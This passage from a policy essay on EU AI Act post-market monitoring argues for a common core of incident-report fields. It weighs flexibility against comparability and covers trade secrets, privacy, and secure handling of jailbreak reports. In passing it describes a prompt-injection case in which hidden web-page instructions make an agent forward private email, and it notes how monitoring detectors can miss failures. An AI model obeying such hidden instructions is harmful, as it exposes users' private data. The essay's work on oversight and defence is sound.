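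A common core is a short list of data fields that every developer reports in the same form, whatever else it monitors. The EU has now chosen the third option for monitoring plans. The original Article 72(3) might have led to the fifth option or something much milder, depending on how much detail the Commission put into the template.

Partial adoption is the main weakness of a voluntary template. In the example where eight developers' reports doubled, at least six had to share a label to set off the analyst's 1% alarm. If five adopted a template that included the label and three kept their own labels, she would just miss the signal. Adopters may also tend to be the companies that already monitor well, since they can fill in a template easily, while a company that barely monitors has a reason to avoid a form that would show how little it does.

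### The case for flexibility

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), an earlier presentation to national officials, states that "Providers need flexibility in post-market monitoring of high-risk AI systems". DIGITALEUROPE supports this flexibility, arguing that monitoring necessarily varies with the system, its setting and the deployer's requirements.

No single failure rate would suit both a coding agent and a credit-scoring model. A coding agent's mistake may be visible in seconds, while a credit-scoring model's mistake may not show until a borrower defaults two years later, and never shows if the mistake was to turn down a good customer. But both developers can report the date of an incident and the version of the model involved. The differences between products are therefore a much stronger argument against prescribing a monitoring plan than against requiring a common core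 of facts.

DIGITALEUROPE also points out that deployers may refuse to let a developer collect data or logs. A prescribed plan could then require measurements that the developer can't make. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations, but its customers' contracts bar it from inspecting 4 million of them. It finds 600 failures in the other 6 million, a rate of 1 in 10,000. Dividing by all 10 million would lower the rate to 0.6 in 10,000 and make the product look safer than it is. The developer can't fill the gap in its data, but it can report both totals so that an analyst divides by the right one.

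Small companies most often cite cost. The *Digital Omnibus Position Paper* (2026) from ACT, an association of app developers, welcomes flexible monitoring as a way to reduce administrative burden. A large developer can spread the cost of a compliance team over millions of users, which a company with nine employees can't do.

Flexibility also burdens small companies, because they have to design the plan themselves. When the Commission consulted small and medium-sized businesses about the AI Act, 30% named uncertainty about its scope and rules as a difficulty, while 8% named bureaucratic hurdles or duplicate procedures. Only 106 companies answered the wider consultation, so these figures are a rough guide. They suggest that a two-page form with clear instructions might be cheaper for a small company than designing its own. Suppliers could help by giving each base model and library an identifier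 that a small developer can copy into the form.

Prescribed metrics also go out of date. Suppose a rule written in 2026 requires developers to count files that an agent deletes without permission. By 2028 most agents might keep old copies of deleted files but sometimes send files to the wrong person. A company could go on counting deletions, report a falling rate every quarter and comply fully with the rule. Changing the rule might take a long time. DIGITALEUROPE calculates that EU laws took about 20 months on average to pass in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, and the AI Act took 39. An implementing act is quicker, but national governments still have to vote on it.

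The law should prescribe the parts of a report that change slowly. Incident reports, for example, will still need a date and a model version in 2036. Failure codes will need frequent revision, so the law should leave them to a technical body, as drug regulators do with the medical dictionary MedDRA.

### What variety gains and loses

The most interesting argument for flexibility is that developers who monitor in different ways will notice different failures. To see how much this could matter, suppose each monitoring method can detect 60% of the kinds of failure that eight developers' models share. The developers either all use the same prescribed method or choose eight methods with independent blind spots.

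| For a given kind of shared failure | One prescribed method | Eight independent methods |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that no developer notices it | 40% | 0.07% |
| Chance that at least three notice it | 60% | 95% |
| Chance that at least six notice it | 60% | 32% |

There is a strong case for using a variety of monitoring methods. If everyone uses the prescribed method, nobody detects 40% of the kinds of failure. If they instead use eight independent methods that each miss 40%, the chance that all eight miss a particular kind is 0.4^8, or less than one in a thousand.

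Uniform monitoring does better in the last row, because the analyst's alarm requires a doubling at six or more developers. Under the prescribed method, all eight developers notice the same 60% of the kinds of failure, and a doubling in any of these would trigger the alarm. Under varied methods, almost every kind of failure is noticed by at least one developer, but only 32% are noticed by six or more.

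Many detectors are similar language models, so real monitoring methods are not independent, and variety helps less than the table suggests. Still, an analyst who receives varied reports should rely less on totals and more on details. If three developers describe the same unusual attack, that may be enough to justify a check even when their counts are not.

A regulator could get some of the benefits of both prescription and flexibility by asking every developer to run the same small check, for instance on a random sample of 10,000 conversations a month, and letting them design the rest of their monitoring themselves. The sample would be too small to catch rare failures, but it would give comparable figures for common ones.

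### The case for comparability

Sidhu and colleagues argue that inconsistency limits what anyone can learn from incidents, because it affects which data companies collect and how they categorise it, and therefore how deep, representative and accurate an analysis can be. They cite Wei and Heim for the view that handling incidents well makes AI safer. They also observe that signs of one incident may be scattered among a cloud provider, a model's developer and the companies that build on the model, none of which can see them all. Citing Stein and colleagues (2024) among others, they conclude that developers' monitoring needs to be combined with information from users, auditors, researchers and public bodies.

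The paper accepts several taxonomies and doesn't call for everything to be uniform. Differences between legal definitions do more damage than differences between taxonomies, because a legal definition determines who has to report. Governments will eventually have to reconcile these definitions. Besides its monitoring guidelines, the paper proposes a common reporting template.

Nobody has yet settled which definition to standardise. Sidhu and colleagues list as open questions where a near miss ends and an incident begins, and how to tell whether a new definition is any good. Regulators can partly avoid this problem by using a form that asks companies for facts about an event instead of how to classify it. If companies report whether anyone was hurt, how badly, and what prevented worse, an analyst can later apply the European definition, the Californian one, or one not yet written. This works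 only for events that companies report, so the reporting threshold has to be at least as broad as the broadest definition the analyst wants to use.

Companies also have reason to fear that comparable figures will be used to rank them, and that the developer with the best detector will look worst because its counts are highest. Publishing detector sensitivity alongside the counts would reduce this problem, as would limiting how regulators may use the reports, as in aviation.

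In the same presentation where it called for flexible AI monitoring, the Commission complained that companies report cybersecurity incidents on different templates and that the data are therefore "not comparable". It cited a survey in which 82% of organisations had to notify more than one authority of an incident and 21% had to notify five. The Commission proposed a single entry point for these reports, and new powers to set common templates for breaches of personal data and incidents at critical infrastructure. It estimated that the entry point would save 160,000 companies a total of €41.5 million a year, or about €260 each.

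These positions conflict less than they seem to, because the Commission wanted to let developers choose how to monitor AI while making companies report cyber incidents in a uniform way. But it left the AI Act out of the proposed entry point.

The industry association DIGITALEUROPE calls in *Digital omnibus* (2026) for one compulsory core template for incident reports, including those under the AI Act, with a few additions for each sector. In its paper on the AI Act, published the same day, it supported dropping the template for monitoring plans under Article 72(3). The two sides therefore disagree much less about incident reports than their dispute over monitoring plans suggests.

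They might still disagree about the fields. DIGITALEUROPE's core covers the format, a description of the incident, its impact, and the company's response. Dixon and Frase, in a 2025 report for CSET that Sidhu and colleagues summarise, propose the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, the people and organisations affected, and the context. The second list is better for finding causes because it includes technical data. At this level of detail, neither list includes how much people used the product or whether the same failure affects other models.

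### Free monitoring with common reports

Requiring a common core of monitoring and leaving each developer free to plan the rest looks like the best compromise. The eight developers would have to file the same failure under the same name. The analyst could link reports of the same event, sort them by model version, and search for a component that the affected products share.

Even a complete form leaves out failures that a developer's monitoring cannot detect. Suppose all eight developers fill in the form perfectly, but only three monitor in a way that can detect a particular failure. The other five honestly report zero. The regulator normally receives 1.5 reports from each of the three, or 4.5 in total. If the failure becomes twice as common everywhere, she receives 9. She would get 9 or more by chance about 4% of the time even if nothing had changed, so an alarm set at the 1% level does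 not go off.

If the form includes each detector's result on a shared test set, the analyst can see that the five detectors catch almost none of the known examples, so their zeros are weak evidence that there were no incidents. She can then ask the five companies to search their logs again with a better detector. Without the test results, those five zeros would look like good news. So the compromise can reveal some gaps in measurement, but only if the common core covers the monitoring as well as the incidents.

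The second search requires logs. Under Article 75a of the amended AI Act, the AI Office can now order a company to keep any data and documents the office considers necessary to check compliance. This applies only to the AI systems that the office itself supervises, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. An order can't recover records the company has already deleted, so the office would have to issue it as soon as a suspicion arose.

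### A possible common core

The core could consist of two short forms. A developer would fill in the first for each incident or near miss, and the second every quarter, even if it had no incidents. Without the quarterly form, regulators couldn't tell whether a developer that reported no incidents had searched, say, 6 million conversations and found none, or hadn't searched at all.

| Field | Form | What the analyst cannot do without it |
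|---|---|---|
| Model and version | Incident | Tell whether a failure began or ended with an update |
| Shared components and their versions | Both | Compare products that use a suspect component with those that don't |
| Dates of the event, its discovery and the report | Incident | Find clusters in time, or separate new failures from old ones found late |
| Failure code and free text | Incident | Count the same failure together, or recode it when categories change |
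| Technique identifier | Incident | Connect one attack that causes several kinds of harm |
| Other models tested, with results | Incident | Tell a failure specific to one model from one that nobody looked for elsewhere |
| Exposure, both total and monitored | Quarterly | Separate a rise in failures from a rise in use |
| Detector sensitivity and dates of any changes | Quarterly | Separate a rise in failures from better detection |

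A shared event number, like the one on American crash reports, would also help.

Both forms should list a product's components because the regulator also needs to know what is in the products that work properly. If six faulty products share a library that 95% of comparable products also use, she has learned almost nothing, and she can't learn from incident reports alone how common the library is.

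The field for other models should include those on which an attack failed as well as those on which it worked. Suppose a developer discovers a jailbreak and tries it on seven competing models, and it works on three. If the developer lists only those three, the analyst may assume that the attack works on every model. If it lists all seven results, she can look for what the three have in common and the other four lack. Some developers will be reluctant to test competitors' models or to report the results, so the form should accept "not tested" as an answer. A public testing institute could then run the attack itself.

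If a regulator had to choose between the failure code and the free text, it should choose the text. Software can now assign a rough code from a good description, but a code doesn't contain enough detail to reconstruct the description.

A well-run company could supply most of these fields with little effort, because it already knows its model versions and dates and can export its usage figures. The list of components is harder to produce because suppliers may not disclose what their services contain. Detector sensitivity is the hardest, since somebody has to build and renew the shared test sets. A regulator could therefore start with versions, dates, free text and exposure instead of waiting until all eight fields are ready. It could add components once suppliers have agreed on identifiers, and require sensitivity only for failures that have a test set.

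Premature and incomplete reports are another risk. DIGITALEUROPE warns that early deadlines in cybersecurity law overwhelm authorities with reports they can't act on. The Commission's proposed entry point would let a company retrieve a report and add to it later. Companies could also complete an AI reporting form in stages, giving the date, version and a short description first, and the component and technique once engineers have found them. The analyst should record when each field arrived, because a batch of late additions could otherwise look like a sudden trend.

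### Trade secrets and privacy

Some of these fields are commercially sensitive. Usage figures show how a product is selling, and a list of components reveals a company's suppliers. In its comments on a different EU law about data sharing, DIGITALEUROPE argues that trade secrets lose their value once they are exposed, whether or not the owner can prove a loss.

An analyst can often work without seeing all of a company's confidential information. To adjust for growth, she only needs to know that use rose from 100 to 140 on an index, not how many customers that represents. She also needs to know that two products share a component, but not the component's name. The regulator could give each component a random number and let only a few people see the list of names. If she found that "component 4417, version 12" appears in every faulty product, she could then ask for its name to warn its users.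 However, an index can't show which of two products fails more often, because that comparison requires the actual amount of use.

Confidentiality can also go too far. DIGITALEUROPE wants the AI Act to stop requiring that technical documentation describe the monitoring system in detail, partly because some processes are confidential. Without such a description, an authority would have a developer's figures but could not find out what they measured. A better rule would keep the description in the documentation and restrict who may read it.

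Privacy is harder to protect in free text than in the other fields. A report about a nurse in a small town who asked a chatbot about a rare illness could identify her without giving her name. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when companies replace names with codes or combine records, because attackers may be able to undo these protections. The common core doesn't need to include names, addresses or whole conversations. Developers could remove personal details from the description and store the original securely for a fixed period in case investigators need it.

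The drawback of this protection is that a database without names can't show that one person has complained about several companies' hiring tools. An authority would have to look for such cases among the complaints people sent it themselves, since it already has their names and could ask permission to compare their complaints.

### Keeping working attacks apart

Attack details are the most dangerous information to collect. A pooled archive for studying shared jailbreaks would contain attacks chosen because they work on many models. Stealing it would give a thief far more than stealing one developer's private files, which contain attacks on that developer's own models. DIGITALEUROPE uses the word "honeypot" for a similar risk at the proposed entry point for cyber incident reports. It also objects to an existing EU duty to report software vulnerabilities before anyone has fixed them. The problem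 is worse for jailbreaks, because a developer may need months to train a weakness out of a model, and some weaknesses return in the next version.

The analyst can group and count the reports using only an identifier and a plain description, such as "instructions hidden in a web page make the agent forward private email". The working text of the attack could stay with the developer, or in a separate store that few people can open, until affected companies have fixed the weakness.

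Someone still has to compare the texts, because attackers reword them and two developers might give the same attack different identifiers. A small team could compare them inside the secure store and send out only the result, for instance that attacks 212 and 387 are versions of the same attack. The team could also run a new attack on several models and fill in the field for other models tested.

In the Commission's design for the cyber entry point, by contrast, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would operate the system and forward each report to the authorities entitled to receive it, but could not read the reports unless another law allowed it to. This limits what a careless or dishonest ENISA employee could leak, but nobody there could notice that five reports describe the same failure, even though all the reports pass through the agency. If AI incident reports go through the same system,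 the law would have to let at least a few analysts read and compare them.
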